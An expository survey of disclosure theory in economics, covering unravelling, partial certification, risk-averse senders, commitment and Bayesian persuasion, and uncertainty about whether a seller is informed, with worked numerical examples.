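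Suppose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100, and a certificate can prove only that it is at least 40. The buyer has privately heard either a good or a bad report about the seller, and the percentage chance of a good report equals her quality. If nobody discloses anything, a buyer with a good report expects a quality of 66.7 and a buyer with a bad report expects 33.3. The seller does not know which report he has heard, so by staying silent she can expect an average price of about 46.7 if her quality is 40 and 66.7 if it is 100.

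Now suppose the buyer assumes that anyone who shows the certificate barely qualified for it. He then pays 40, and every seller with a certificate is better off not showing it. There is therefore an equilibrium in which no seller shows the certificate. There is also one in which every seller who qualifies shows it, if that is what the buyer expects.

A seller with quality 40 earns less by staying silent than anyone else who qualifies, so she has the most to gain by showing the certificate. Under D1, a standard test of off-path beliefs, the buyer should therefore suspect that a seller who shows it is the weakest who qualifies, because D1 attributes a deviation to the types who would most readily deviate. Without the private reports, all silent sellers would get the same price and be equally tempted to disclose. The buyer would then have no reason to single out the weakest, and would estimate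 the quality of a seller who shows a certificate at 70, the average of those who qualify.

Harbaugh and To also examine how sellers and buyers adjust to each other step by step. Suppose that at first only sellers with qualities from 40 to 70 show the certificate. Buyers come to see it as a sign of middling quality, so sellers above 64 stop showing it. Buyers then think even less of it, the upper limit falls to 56 and then to 44, and finally nobody shows it. If the upper limit starts above 80, it rises instead until everyone who qualifies discloses. When the buyer's information separates the best sellers from the rest more sharply, there can also be a stable equilibrium in between, such as one where sellers from 40 to 87 show the certificate and those above 87 rely on their reputation.

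The proofs by Grossman and Milgrom rely on a seller refusing any price below what her product is worth, because she can always get that price by showing its quality. Harbaugh and To's certificate shows only that quality is at least 40, so a seller who qualifies can be sure of getting only 40, even if her product is worth more. Silence is also worth more to the best sellers than to the others, so they are no longer the first to disclose.

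A stricter standard, or one with more grades, restores unravelling. If the certificate requires a quality of 60, a seller who just qualifies gets at least 60 by showing it and only 53.3 on average by staying silent, so in the only equilibrium everyone who qualifies discloses. If there is also a lower grade for qualities from 40 to 60, buyers no longer believe that a silent seller's quality could be above 60, and sellers with the lower grade disclose too.

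As a real-life parallel, Harbaugh and To counted how often economists with doctorates used titles such as "Dr" or "Professor" in 26 departments in one US state. In departments with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title in their voicemail greeting and 1 of 124 on a course syllabus. In departments without them, 33 of 121 and 29 of 70 did. That fits the model, though the two kinds of department may simply have different customs.

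### An audience with unknown tastes

A buyer who wants to assume the worst also has to know what the seller would consider good news. In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng give the example of a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns. Some voters may want to see a high income, as proof of success, while others may want to see a low one, which would excuse the small amount of tax the politician is known to have paid.

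This kind of uncertainty alone does not stop unravelling. The politician can still work out how well each possible income would be received on average, and a politician whose income has the best average reception has a reason to publish it. Bond and Zeng therefore also assume that the sender dislikes risk.

The main case is a firm that sells securities and knows how variable its cash flow is. In a simple numerical version, variability is scored from 0 to 100. Half of all investors like variability and would pay the score itself, and the other half dislike it and would pay 100 minus the score. A firm that discloses a score of 50 gets 50 from either kind. A firm that discloses 0 or 100 has an equal chance of getting nothing or 100. If the firm's owner values a sum of money at its square root, she would be as happy with a certain 25 as with that gamble.

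Suppose now that firms with scores below 20 or above 80 stay silent. Both kinds of investor expect a silent firm to be worth 50 on average and, because they too dislike uncertainty, offer perhaps 45. An owner whose firm scores exactly 20 or 80 is indifferent between the gamble of disclosing and a certain 45. Firms with scores between 20 and 80 do better by disclosing, and firms with more extreme scores do better by staying silent, so the investors' expectations are correct.

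In this example a silent owner accepts an average price 5 below what disclosure would bring her. The proofs assume that a seller leaves the silent group whenever it brings her less on average than disclosure would, which rules this out. If owners did not mind risk, they would leave and every firm would disclose. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium when owners are cautious. If investors took every silent firm to have a score of 0, silence would itself be the gamble between 0 and 100, and nobody would choose it.

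### A buyer who sets the price

In Grossman's model the seller sets the price, and in Milgrom's the buyer and seller both take it as given. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, let the uninformed side set it. Their informed party is a buyer who faces a monopolist, but they note that the roles could be reversed. With the roles reversed, one of their examples runs as follows.

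A seller owns a house, and only she knows the least she would accept for it, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The house is worth 150 to the buyer, who makes a single offer. She accepts an offer of P with probability P/100, and he then gains 150 − P, so his best offer is 75. She rejects it one time in four, even though the house is always worth at least 50 more to him than to her.

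If she proves the exact amount she would accept, he offers that and she gains nothing. She does better by proving only whether the amount is above 75. He then offers 100 if it is, and 75 as before if it is not. The sale now always goes through, her expected gain rises from about 28 to about 31, and the buyer gains too.

In Grossman's proof, the monopolist can guarantee herself the full value of her product by revealing everything, but the owner of the house gets only what would make her indifferent to selling, so her guaranteed gain is zero. Any vague statement that leads to a sale brings her at least as much. No member of a group that keeps quiet together therefore has a reason to break its silence by revealing everything.

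Glode and colleagues first prove that partial disclosure is best when the informed party fixes a disclosure plan in advance. If she chooses what to disclose after learning her own value, full, partial and zero disclosure can all be equilibria. This is because the buyer can respond to any unexpected statement by assuming that she would accept the lowest amount consistent with it, and offering that amount. They then apply two tests to discard implausible equilibria. One drops an equilibrium if another is at least as good for every informed type and better for at least one. The other drops an equilibrium if some types could credibly identify themselves and gain by it. Under either test, only partial disclosure remains, and every worthwhile sale goes through.

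### Choosing among equilibria

In the cases of the modest seller, the cautious firm and the homeowner, full disclosure is one equilibrium among several. Much of the literature selects the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, instead ask which equilibria survive when a group of sender types can announce that all its members will switch to a new message or mix of messages. The announcement is credible if the receiver, believing it, would respond in a way that benefits every member, and if no type outside the group is both able and willing to join in. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can make a credible announcement.

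In one example, an incumbent politician knows whether the times call for a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, with even odds, and can either prove it or keep quiet. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the right challenger, 0 from electing the wrong one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. A voter who learns the truth always replaces the incumbent, so the incumbent prefers to say nothing. Even so, there is an equilibrium in which the voter always learns the truth, but it requires the voter to respond to silence by being at least 90% sure that the times call for, say, a left-wing challenger.

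This equilibrium satisfies Hagenbach and colleagues' condition. The incumbent loses office whichever state he reveals, so neither type wants to be mistaken for the other, and the voter may suspect either one. But both types have the same reason to stay silent, so the voter has no grounds to suspect one more than the other. The incumbent could announce that he would stay silent in either state, and a voter who believed him would keep him in office. Only the equilibrium in which both types stay silent is coalition-proof.

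Silence does not always pass the test. In another example, a product has high or low quality and also an irrelevant feature, A or B, that the seller would rather not reveal. The four combinations are equally likely. If everyone stays silent, each seller gets √0.5, or about 0.71. This is the best equilibrium for sellers on average, but high-quality sellers can get 1 by announcing that they will prove their quality and keep the feature hidden, which no low-quality seller can copy. In the coalition-proof outcome, unravelling reveals quality but the feature stays hidden.

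Full disclosure passes the test in the five-quality example. If any group announced that its members would all stay silent, each would get the group's average quality, so the best member would be no better off than before. Full disclosure fails in the example of the cautious firms, because those with scores below 20 or above 80 could announce that they would all stay silent, and each would prefer a guaranteed 45 to the gamble of disclosing.

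Gieczewski and Titova assume that what the sender wants from the receiver does not depend on her type, which excludes Sally and the owner of the house. Even then, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. One always exists with two types, but they construct an example with three types in which every equilibrium can be upset by some credible announcement.

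## What changes if the seller or the buyer can commit in advance

So far the seller has decided what to show after learning her quality, and the buyer has decided how to respond after seeing it. Without commitment, neither could credibly make a promise that they would later gain by breaking. A seller might commit by signing a contract with a certifier that publishes every result, and a buyer might commit by publishing a purchasing rule that he cannot change. The outcome depends on who can commit, and in some settings the ability to commit brings no benefit.

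### The seller's interest before and after she learns her quality

Suppose the seller whose product is worth between 0 and 100 could choose a disclosure policy before learning its quality. She gets 50 if she promises always to stay silent, and 50 on average if she promises to disclose everything. If she promises to disclose only qualities above 80, she gets an average of 90 a fifth of the time and 40 the rest of the time, which also averages 50. Every policy gives the same average price because the buyer's estimates are right on average. A seller who cares only about the average price therefore gains nothing from commitment, unless disclosure costs money, in which case promising silence saves her that cost.

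A seller who dislikes risk does gain from being able to commit to silence. Suppose her payoff is the square root of the price. Silence then gives her √50, or 7.07, while full disclosure gives her 6.67 on average, which is what she would get from a certain price of 44.4. Before she learns her quality, she would therefore pay up to 5.6 to be able to commit to silence.

If the seller cannot commit, her promise to stay silent is not credible. If she learns that her quality is 100, she gets 10 by showing her certificate and 7.07 by staying silent. Every seller with quality above 50 also gains by disclosing. Once the buyer expects these sellers to disclose, the price paid to a silent seller falls, and unravelling continues until quality is fully revealed. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) uses a version of this example, in which full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome,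 although a seller who could commit would do best to reveal nothing.

In Bond and Zeng's model, cautious firms could stay silent because they were still uncertain how disclosure would turn out when they decided. The seller here does not face that risk, because the only uncertainty was about her own quality, which she knows by the time she decides.

If the seller's payoff were the square of the price, she would get 3,333 on average from full disclosure and 2,500 from silence. She would not need to commit to full disclosure, because unravelling leads to it anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the general rule for a seller who can commit. She does best by revealing nothing if her payoff is a concave function of the buyer's beliefs, like the square root, and by revealing everything if it is convex, like the square. Often it is neither, and then she may do best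 by revealing part of what she knows.

### A test that lets some bad products pass

Kamenica and Gentzkow use the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty, but the example works equally well with a seller and a buyer. Suppose 30% of products are good and 70% are bad, and the buyer buys if he thinks the chance of a good product is at least one half. He never buys if he learns nothing, and he buys 30% of the time if he learns each product's quality.

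Suppose the seller commits to a test, and to reporting its result, before she knows anything about the product. She chooses a test that every good product passes and that three in seven bad products also pass. Good products that pass make up 30% of all products, and bad products that pass make up another 30%. A buyer who sees a pass therefore puts the chance of a good product at exactly one half, so he buys, and the seller sells 60% of the time. The buyer knows how the test works and that she designed it to sell as much as possible.

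No test can get the buyer to buy more than 60% of the time. His belief after the test must average 30%, the same as his belief before it, and he buys only when his belief is at least 50%. If he bought more often than that 60%, his average belief would exceed 30%.

| What the seller does | Products sold | Buyer makes the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
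| Commits to the best test | 60% | 70% |

The buyer makes the right choice no more often with the test the seller commits to than with no information. When he buys, he is indifferent between buying and not buying, so only the seller benefits from the information.

Suppose instead that the seller knows her quality and chooses what to say. To copy the test, a good seller would always say "good or bad", while a bad seller would say the same three times in seven and otherwise admit that her product is bad. But a bad seller who is supposed to admit it would break the rule, because the vague statement would bring her a sale. If every bad seller makes that statement, the chance that the product is good is at most 30%, and the buyer stops buying. The good sellers then prove their quality, and sales fall to 30%. Here the bad sellers break the rule, whereas in the case of promised silence the best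 sellers broke the promise. The good sellers have no reason to object to this rule, because they sell either way.

### Vagueness that needs no promise

When quality can take many values, a seller can sometimes do as well without commitment as with it. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the price is 0.6, so the buyer buys if he expects a quality of at least 0.6. Under full disclosure, 40% of sellers make a sale. Suppose instead that every seller with quality of at least 0.2 says "my quality is at least 0.2", and the others admit their quality. A buyer who hears that statement expects 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1, and buys, so 80% of sellers make a sale.

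No seller wants to depart from this. Sellers above 0.2 already make a sale and can get nothing more. Sellers below 0.2 cannot truthfully make the statement, and if they make a different one, such as "at least 0.1", a skeptical buyer assumes the lowest quality it allows and refuses. A committed seller could not do better, because adding any more low qualities to the group would pull its average below 0.6.

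*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* shows that this holds generally. If the buyer has only two choices and quality varies continuously, some equilibrium gives the seller as much as she could get by committing. With only two qualities, the committed rule has to treat identical bad sellers differently, so that three in seven make a sale and the rest do not. Without commitment, every bad seller would choose the treatment that leads to a sale. When quality varies continuously, the rule can include sellers with quality between 0.2 and 0.6 along with the good ones and exclude those below 0.2, who cannot truthfully claim to be in the included group.

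Even an irrelevant difference between products would let the seller do as well without commitment. Suppose there are 100 products with serial numbers that the buyer can check, and he knows that numbers 1 to 30 are good and the rest are bad. Every seller with a number up to 60 can state that her number is no higher than 60. Half of these products are good, so the buyer buys, and the seller again sells 60% of the time. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* proves that, when the buyer has two choices, the seller's payoff in the best equilibrium can get arbitrarily close to her commitment payoff if every type is rare enough.

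In the example with a price of 0.6, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, and so is every arrangement in which all sellers above some cutoff between 0.2 and 0.6 make the same statement. Under full disclosure, the buyer gains 0.2 on average from each purchase, or 0.08 per seller he meets. When everyone above 0.2 makes the same statement, he gains nothing on average. A law requiring sellers to state their exact quality would therefore help him if sellers would otherwise settle on that last equilibrium, whereas in Grossman's and Milgrom's models it would change nothing.

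With a third choice, commitment can matter again. Shishkin and colleagues return to their buyer who can take nothing, the product alone or the product with an add-on. On the scale from 0 to 100, he takes the product alone if he expects a quality of at least 50 and the add-on as well from 75. The seller earns 1 if he takes both. Suppose she earns 0.5 if he takes only the product. Her best committed policy then forms three groups:

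- Sellers below 25 sell nothing.
- Sellers between 31.25 and 68.75 sell the product alone.
- Sellers above 68.75, together with those between 25 and 31.25, sell the add-on too.

The few weak sellers in the third group bring its average down to exactly 75, the lowest it can go. The policy earns 0.56 on average, against 0.375 under full disclosure. It needs no commitment. The best seller in the middle group has a quality of 68.75, and she would still sell only the product if she proved it.

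If the product alone earns 0.6, the best policy extends the middle group to 82.8. Sellers between 75 and 82.8 could then sell the add-on by proving their quality, so the policy requires commitment. Without commitment, the best equilibrium ends the middle group at 75. This lowers the seller's average earnings only from 0.6125 to 0.609, while full disclosure would earn her 0.4. Shishkin and colleagues prove that commitment has no value in such cases if the most profitable sale is worth enough more than the others. They also apply the idea to Milgrom's buyer, who chooses a quantity. If he can buy only whole units, the seller may again be able to withhold information and earn as much as she would with commitment.

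### Sellers who gain nothing by revealing everything

In those examples, the seller can be vague because the buyer has few ways to respond. Glode and colleagues' homeowner can also be vague, even though her buyer can offer any price, because full disclosure would leave her with no gain from the sale.

Her partial disclosure brought her about 31 on average. The buyer can always ignore what he hears and offer 75, which gives him 56.25 on average. The house is worth 150 to him and 50 on average to her, so a sale creates an average gain of 100. That leaves at most 43.75 for her, whatever her disclosure policy. Ali and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris that implies a committed owner can reach this ceiling, and they prove that an uncommitted owner can get arbitrarily close to it.

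Their theorem covers any payoffs, for either side, that a committed disclosure policy could produce. It rests on three conditions:

- The seller never does better by revealing everything than by leaving the buyer with some other belief consistent with her type.
- Every statement has a worst-case type, as in Hagenbach and colleagues' condition.
- The seller's type varies continuously, and a slight change in the buyer's beliefs can settle any tie between his best responses without moving him far from the one he would have chosen.

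The main obstacle is the same as with the bad seller in the 30% example. A committed policy might put an owner who would accept 40 in each of two groups half of the time, but if she could choose, she would always join the group that gets the higher offer. Ali and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the range of amounts owners would accept into thin slices and assigning some slices near 40 to one group and some to the other. Each owner then belongs to only one group and cannot truthfully claim to be in the other, while the buyer's beliefs about each group hardly change.

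The trick fails if there are only two types and neither is rare. Suppose a house is worth 100 to the buyer, and the owner is equally likely to accept 20 or to insist on 80. An uninformed buyer offers 20, so no owner gains anything. An owner who can commit in advance could promise to reveal her figure two-thirds of the time when it is 20, and to stay silent otherwise. A silent owner would then accept 20 with probability one in four, and the buyer would do equally well by offering 20 or 80. If he offers 80, a silent owner who would have accepted 20 gains 60. Without commitment, every owner who would accept 20 stays silent, so the buyer goes back to offering 20 and the gain disappears.

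The theorem covers every achievable outcome, including ones that are bad for the seller. Ali and colleagues apply it to insurance, where a customer knows her own risk and can show medical evidence to a monopoly insurer. Some people want to let insurers use genetic tests that customers volunteer because they think this leads to better contracts, while others fear that customers will have no real choice about disclosing. In some of the model's equilibria, the customer does almost as well as under the best committed policy, and in others she is worse off than if she could not disclose at all. The effect of allowing volunteered tests therefore depends on which equilibrium people settle on.

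### Committing to the test but not to the report

Kamenica and Gentzkow's seller fixes the test in advance and promises to report whatever result it gives. They show that the promise to report is unnecessary. If the buyer sees which test she has chosen but not the result, and she can hide the result or describe it vaguely but cannot lie about it, the equilibrium outcomes are the same. Unravelling still occurs because the buyer knows that a result exists and takes silence to mean a fail. This equivalence depends on the buyer seeing the design of the test and on the seller knowing nothing about the product beyond what the test shows.

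Real arrangements sometimes come close to this kind of commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials, which researchers must register publicly before enrolling patients if they want to publish in the leading medical journals. A soft-drink maker commits itself in the same way when it holds a public taste test, and a school does so when it adopts a coarse grading scale.

If the seller chooses her test in secret, the range of claims she can prove partly replaces commitment. Escudé gives the example of a product that has a one-in-four chance of being good, which the seller can test as thoroughly as she likes. She earns nothing if the buyer puts the chance that it is good below 40%, 1 if he puts it between 40% and 80%, and 3 from 80% upwards. If the test were public, she would design it to leave the buyer's belief at either 0% or 80%, earning 0.94 on average.

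If the test is secret and the seller can prove only that the chance is at least 50%, the buyer, still skeptical, takes this claim to mean exactly 50%, so the seller might as well run a test that supports no higher figure. The outcome changes if she can prove other claims too.

| What the seller can prove | Buyer's belief after good news | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance is at least 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
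| Chance is at least 50%, or at least 90% | 90% | 0.83 |
| Only that the product is certainly good | 100% | 0.75 |
| Anything, or the test is public | 80% | 0.94 |

Escudé proves that extra claims act like extra commitment power if they let the seller use a single claim to distinguish more of her possible results from every worse result. If she can do this for all of them, she earns as much as with full commitment. The buyer would prefer that she could prove only certainty. He learns the most in that case, because she has to find out everything before she can make any convincing claim.

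Being able to prove more can also hurt the seller. If she cannot prove anything better than what the buyer already believes, she may do best by learning nothing and saying so. Once she can prove good news, though, the buyer no longer believes her when she says she has no information.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a seller who keeps both of Kamenica and Gentzkow's promises for one test but may then run more tests in private and show only the results she likes. Their motivating example is the drug industry, where firms register some trials in advance and can run others later. They cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose results had to be reported by law, of which only 41% had results reported within the one-year deadline.

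In their example, the seller earns 0 if the buyer's belief that the product is good is below one third, 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and 3 above that. Suppose the initial chance that the product is good is one in four. Her best public test leaves the buyer with a belief of either zero or one third, and earns her 1.5 on average. But when his belief is one third, she has a reason to run a second test in secret. She would show him the result if it proved that the product is good, earning 3 instead of 2, and hide it if it showed that the product is bad. A buyer who suspects this will lower his belief when she shows him no second result, and even a small drop below one third reduces her earnings to 0.

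Dai and colleagues call a buyer's belief non-credible if the seller could gain by revealing more once the buyer holds it. They prove that, in a broad class of cases like this one, the seller can get her full commitment payoff whatever the buyer thinks about her capacity for further tests if and only if her best public test never leads to such a belief. The test that three in seven bad products pass meets this condition. A seller whose product passed already makes the sale, and one whose product failed knows that it is bad, so neither could gain by revealing more.

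The seller loses out only if the buyer is unsure how many tests she can run. If he knows that she can run at most three more, she can run three worthless ones and show him all the results, which proves that she is hiding nothing. When he is almost certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which she gets nearly the full payoff.

### A buyer who fixes his response

The buyer may also be the one who commits. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) studies a seller who wants a buyer to accept. It defines a signalling scheme, which fixes what the seller shows in each case, and a decision scheme, which fixes the probability that the buyer accepts after each message. Milgrom's buyer who ignores all reports would be following a decision scheme, but one that would make him worse off.

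If unravelling already reveals everything to the buyer, he gains nothing by committing in advance. Commitment can help him when some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose sellers are split equally among three types: those with a product worth 90 and a report proving it, those with a product worth 30 and a report proving it, and those with a product worth 60 and no report. The buyer's loss is the square of the difference between the price and what the product is worth. Without commitment, sellers whose product is worth 90 show their reports and get 90. Sellers whose product is worth 30 hide theirs, so every silent seller gets 45, the average of 30 and 60.

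The buyer does no better by announcing prices in advance, because he ends up paying every seller what he would have paid anyway. He would like to pay 60 for silence and 30 for a bad report, but then sellers with bad reports would stay silent. To get them to disclose, he must pay at least as much for a bad report as for silence, and the closest he can then get to 60 and 30 is to pay 45 for both.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, explain why this holds. Within any group of sellers he cannot tell apart in equilibrium, the buyer would like to identify those who are better than the group's average and pay them more. Those sellers would like that too, so if they have not identified themselves, they must lack the evidence to do so, and a promise from the buyer cannot give it to them. He would also like to identify the worse sellers, who may well be hiding evidence.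 He could get them to show it by promising to pay them more, but he wants the evidence only so that he can pay them less.

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein reached this conclusion in 2004 and 2006 for a listener who can only accept or reject and a speaker who always wants acceptance. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, extended it to a buyer who sets a reward, when the seller always wants the highest reward and the buyer wants it to fit the seller's type. Their result requires conditions on the structure of the evidence and on what they call the prominence of truth. They select equilibria known as truth-leaning, which Shaofei Jiang (2020) describes in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*. In these equilibria, a seller who is indifferent tells the whole truth, and a buyer who sees an unexpected disclosure takes it at face value. Jiang also shows that such an equilibrium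 may not exist if the buyer has a finite number of actions.

Ben-Porath and colleagues allow for several informed parties, as when a dean has one job to give to one of several departments. Each department knows how good its likely hire would be, and all of them want the job. The dean gains nothing by announcing in advance how he will weigh their evidence. Each department just wants to convince him that its candidate is as good as possible, so one can work out its best disclosure separately from the others'. The result requires that the parties' private information is independent, that no money changes hands, and that each party can present all the evidence she has. Different types of the same party must also rank the possible outcomes either identically or in exactly opposite order. Finally, what the dean gains from each party must be proportional to how well that party does, with a positive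 or negative weight that depends on her type.

The buyer's best outcome under commitment is also an equilibrium outcome without it, but the result does not guarantee that he gets that equilibrium. When quality runs from 0 to 1 and the price is 0.6, full disclosure gives him his best possible outcome, but he gains nothing if every seller with quality above 0.2 makes the same vague statement. If he could commit to buying only on proof that quality is at least 0.6, he would rule out the equilibrium with vague statements.

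In Sally's case, commitment does more for Rayco, the uninformed side, than select an equilibrium. Rayco could get every test result disclosed by refusing to hire Sally if she stays silent, provided that it would rather leave the post empty than guess. If it would rather guess, it will want to hire her even if she is silent. If she knows this, she has no reason to fear a refusal unless Rayco has made a binding promise to refuse. Ben-Porath and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because the two types agree that no job is the worst outcome but disagree about which job is best. No equilibrium without commitment reveals Sally's ability, so Rayco gains from being able to bind itself.

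## When the buyer does not know whether the seller is informed

A buyer who assumes the worst about silence also assumes that the seller has something to hide. To drop this second assumption, Milgrom suggested letting the number of pieces of data the salesman holds vary at random. In the simplest version, the number is either one or zero, so the seller either knows the quality of her product or knows nothing. If she knows nothing, she cannot prove that she is uninformed.

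Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, approached this problem from accounting. Managers have forecasts of annual earnings whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. The unravelling argument implies that they should release all such forecasts, yet they seem reluctant to. (Information that rivals could use is different because revealing it harms the firm, and some later models combine the two problems.) Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that managers' earnings forecasts account for 16% of the variance in the average firm's quarterly stock returns.

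The more widely adopted of Dye's two explanations is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Farrell's *Voluntary disclosure* (1985) is a related working paper, first dated November 1984.

### The price of silence

Suppose again that the product is worth between 0 and 100, but that the seller knows its quality only with probability p, which does not depend on the quality. If she knows it, she has a certificate that she can show for free, and otherwise she can only stay silent.

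Suppose p is one half, so that 50 of 100 sellers are informed. If nobody discloses, the buyer pays 50, so the informed sellers with quality above 50 show their certificates. That leaves 50 uninformed sellers, whose products are worth 50 on average, and about 25 informed ones, whose products are worth 25 on average. The buyer now pays 41.7 for a product without a certificate. Informed sellers with quality between 41.7 and 50 then disclose, and the price settles at 41.4. In the original example, the price halved in every round toward zero. Here the uninformed sellers keep the average up because they have no certificates to show and must stay silent at any price.

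The same reasoning gives the price for any p. Call it P. Informed sellers with quality above P disclose, and those below P keep quiet. The silent group then consists of the uninformed, a share 1 − p of all sellers with an average quality of 50, and the informed sellers below P, a share p × P/100 with an average quality of P/2. The buyer pays the average of the whole group:

P = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (P/100) × (P/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × P/100].

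Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in P, whose positive solution is

P = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Chance that the seller is informed | Price of silence | Share of silent sellers who know their quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 3.1 | 97% |

Unravelling returns as p, the probability that the seller is informed, approaches 1, but slowly. If 10 out of 1,000 sellers are uninformed, 100 stay silent, and 90 of those know their product's value and are hiding it. The buyer knows these proportions and still pays a silent seller 9.1, because the 10 uninformed sellers have products worth 50 on average. For that price to fall to 1, no more than about one seller in 10,000 could be uninformed.

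Informed sellers who stay silent gain at the expense of uninformed sellers. With p at one half, each of the 50 uninformed sellers gets 41.4 for a product worth 50 on average, a loss of 8.6. About 21 informed sellers stay silent and gain an average of 20.7 each, which adds up to the same amount. If uninformed sellers could prove their ignorance, they would do so and get 50. Only sellers hiding bad news would then be silent, and unravelling would lead them to disclose too. But uninformed sellers have no such proof, because laboratories issue reports only for tests that took place.

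Milgrom's proof fails at the same point, because it relies on every seller being able to report exactly what she knows. An uninformed seller's exact report is "I know nothing", and the buyer has no reason to believe it.

*With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) restates the result for a wide class of distributions. There is a single disclosure threshold, which lies below the average quality and falls as p rises. King and Wallin tested the model in the laboratory. Outside news can also change what investors infer from a manager's silence. If they hear something bad about a firm and the manager then reveals that matters are not so bad, they learn that he had been withholding information.

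### Fines and other motives

Penalties meant to deter a seller from hiding information can make her disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages if she is caught withholding an estimate of the asset's value. He found that she discloses less often when the damages are larger or when she is more likely to be caught.

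The 0-to-100 example shows how this can happen. Let p be one half, and suppose a silent seller who knew her quality must on average refund half of what the buyer overpaid. Because the buyer expects this refund, the buyer will pay more for a product without a certificate, about 44.9 instead of 41.4. Without the refund, a seller with quality 43 would show her certificate. With it, she hides the certificate, because silence brings her 44.9 less an expected refund of about 1, which is more than the 43 she would get by disclosing. The refund hurts the worst sellers most, but they would stay silent with or without it. The seller at the threshold owes nothing, because she gets exactly what her product is worth.

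In another variation, Hummel and colleagues let the response the sender wants from the receiver depend on the truth. They find that full disclosure is never an equilibrium once the receiver doubts whether the sender is informed, and that what she withholds depends on how closely the response she wants follows the truth. They quote Warren Buffett's statement, in Berkshire Hathaway's 1988 annual report, that he would rather see the company's shares trade close to their real value than as high as possible.

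Suppose again that the seller wants the buyer to overestimate her quality by exactly 10 points. If p is again one half, a buyer who hears nothing expects a quality of 48, and informed sellers with quality between 28 and 48 stay silent. A seller with quality 10 wants the buyer to believe 20. Disclosure puts his estimate 10 points below that target, while silence puts it 28 points above, so she discloses. Hummel and colleagues derive the testable prediction that managers who only want a high share price will hide their worst news and publish moderately bad news, while managers whose interests are close to investors' will do the opposite.

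### The lowest price any rule could produce

The price of a silent product can also be found without following the rounds or solving an equation. Suppose the buyer believed that informed sellers disclose above a threshold chosen at random, and worked out what a silent product would then be worth. With p at one half, he would get the following values.

| Threshold the buyer has in mind | Average quality of silent sellers |
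|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 43.3 |
| 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 60 | 42.5 |
| 80 | 45.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 |

The lowest figure, 41.4, is the equilibrium price. If we start with a group of only uninformed sellers and add informed sellers from the worst upward, each newcomer lowers the group's average quality while her own quality is below it and raises it once hers is above. The average is therefore lowest when the informed sellers in the group are exactly those whose quality is below the average. This is also the equilibrium condition, because those are the sellers who get a higher price by staying silent than by disclosing their quality.

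Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer established this for a given source of information in 2011. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, call it the minimum principle and extend it to a seller who chooses her own test. It holds for every disclosure rule, including ones without a threshold, because hiding a good result or showing a bad one can only raise the average of those who remain silent. They regard it as a broad generalization of unravelling. If the buyer is certain that the seller is informed, the lowest price any rule could produce after silence is zero, which gives Grossman's and Milgrom's result. If he is uncertain, he still interprets her silence as unfavourably as he can, but he no longer concludes that she has the worst product, since she may be uninformed.

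### Whether to find out

So far, whether the seller is informed has been a matter of chance, but often she chooses whether to pay for a test. Suppose she starts out knowing no more than the buyer and can buy a test that reveals the quality exactly. Nobody else sees whether she has bought it.

The first case is a law that obliges the seller to publish any result she has. If she obeys it, silence can only mean that she has not tested, and the buyer pays 50. If she tests, she is paid the true quality, which is also 50 on average, so a test that costs anything is a waste of her money. Georgiadis makes the same calculation for two qualities in the lecture notes *Module 13*.

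Without the law, she can test, show a good result and hide a bad one. If buyers do not expect her to test, she gets 50 by staying silent. Half of the time, the test will find a quality above that, worth 75 on average. Testing therefore raises her average price to 62.5, so she will pay up to 12.5 for it. But buyers can work this out too, and as they come to suspect that silent sellers have tested, they offer them less. This makes testing more attractive still. When buyers are sure that everyone has tested, a silent seller gets nothing and the test is worth 50 to her.

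When the test is cheap, every seller tests and discloses if no law requires disclosure, but no seller tests if one does. A law meant to inform buyers therefore leaves them uninformed. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) call this paradoxical in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

If the test costs between 12.5 and 50, the outcome without the law depends on what buyers expect. Suppose it costs 20. If buyers expect her not to test, she does not test and gets 50. If they expect her to test, they assume the worst when she discloses nothing, so she tests and is left with 30 on average. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) finds the same tendency, which it calls expectation conformity, when the parties to a contract secretly gather information before drawing it up. It also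 finds that the parties can invest too much in information, which can make disclosure laws worthwhile.

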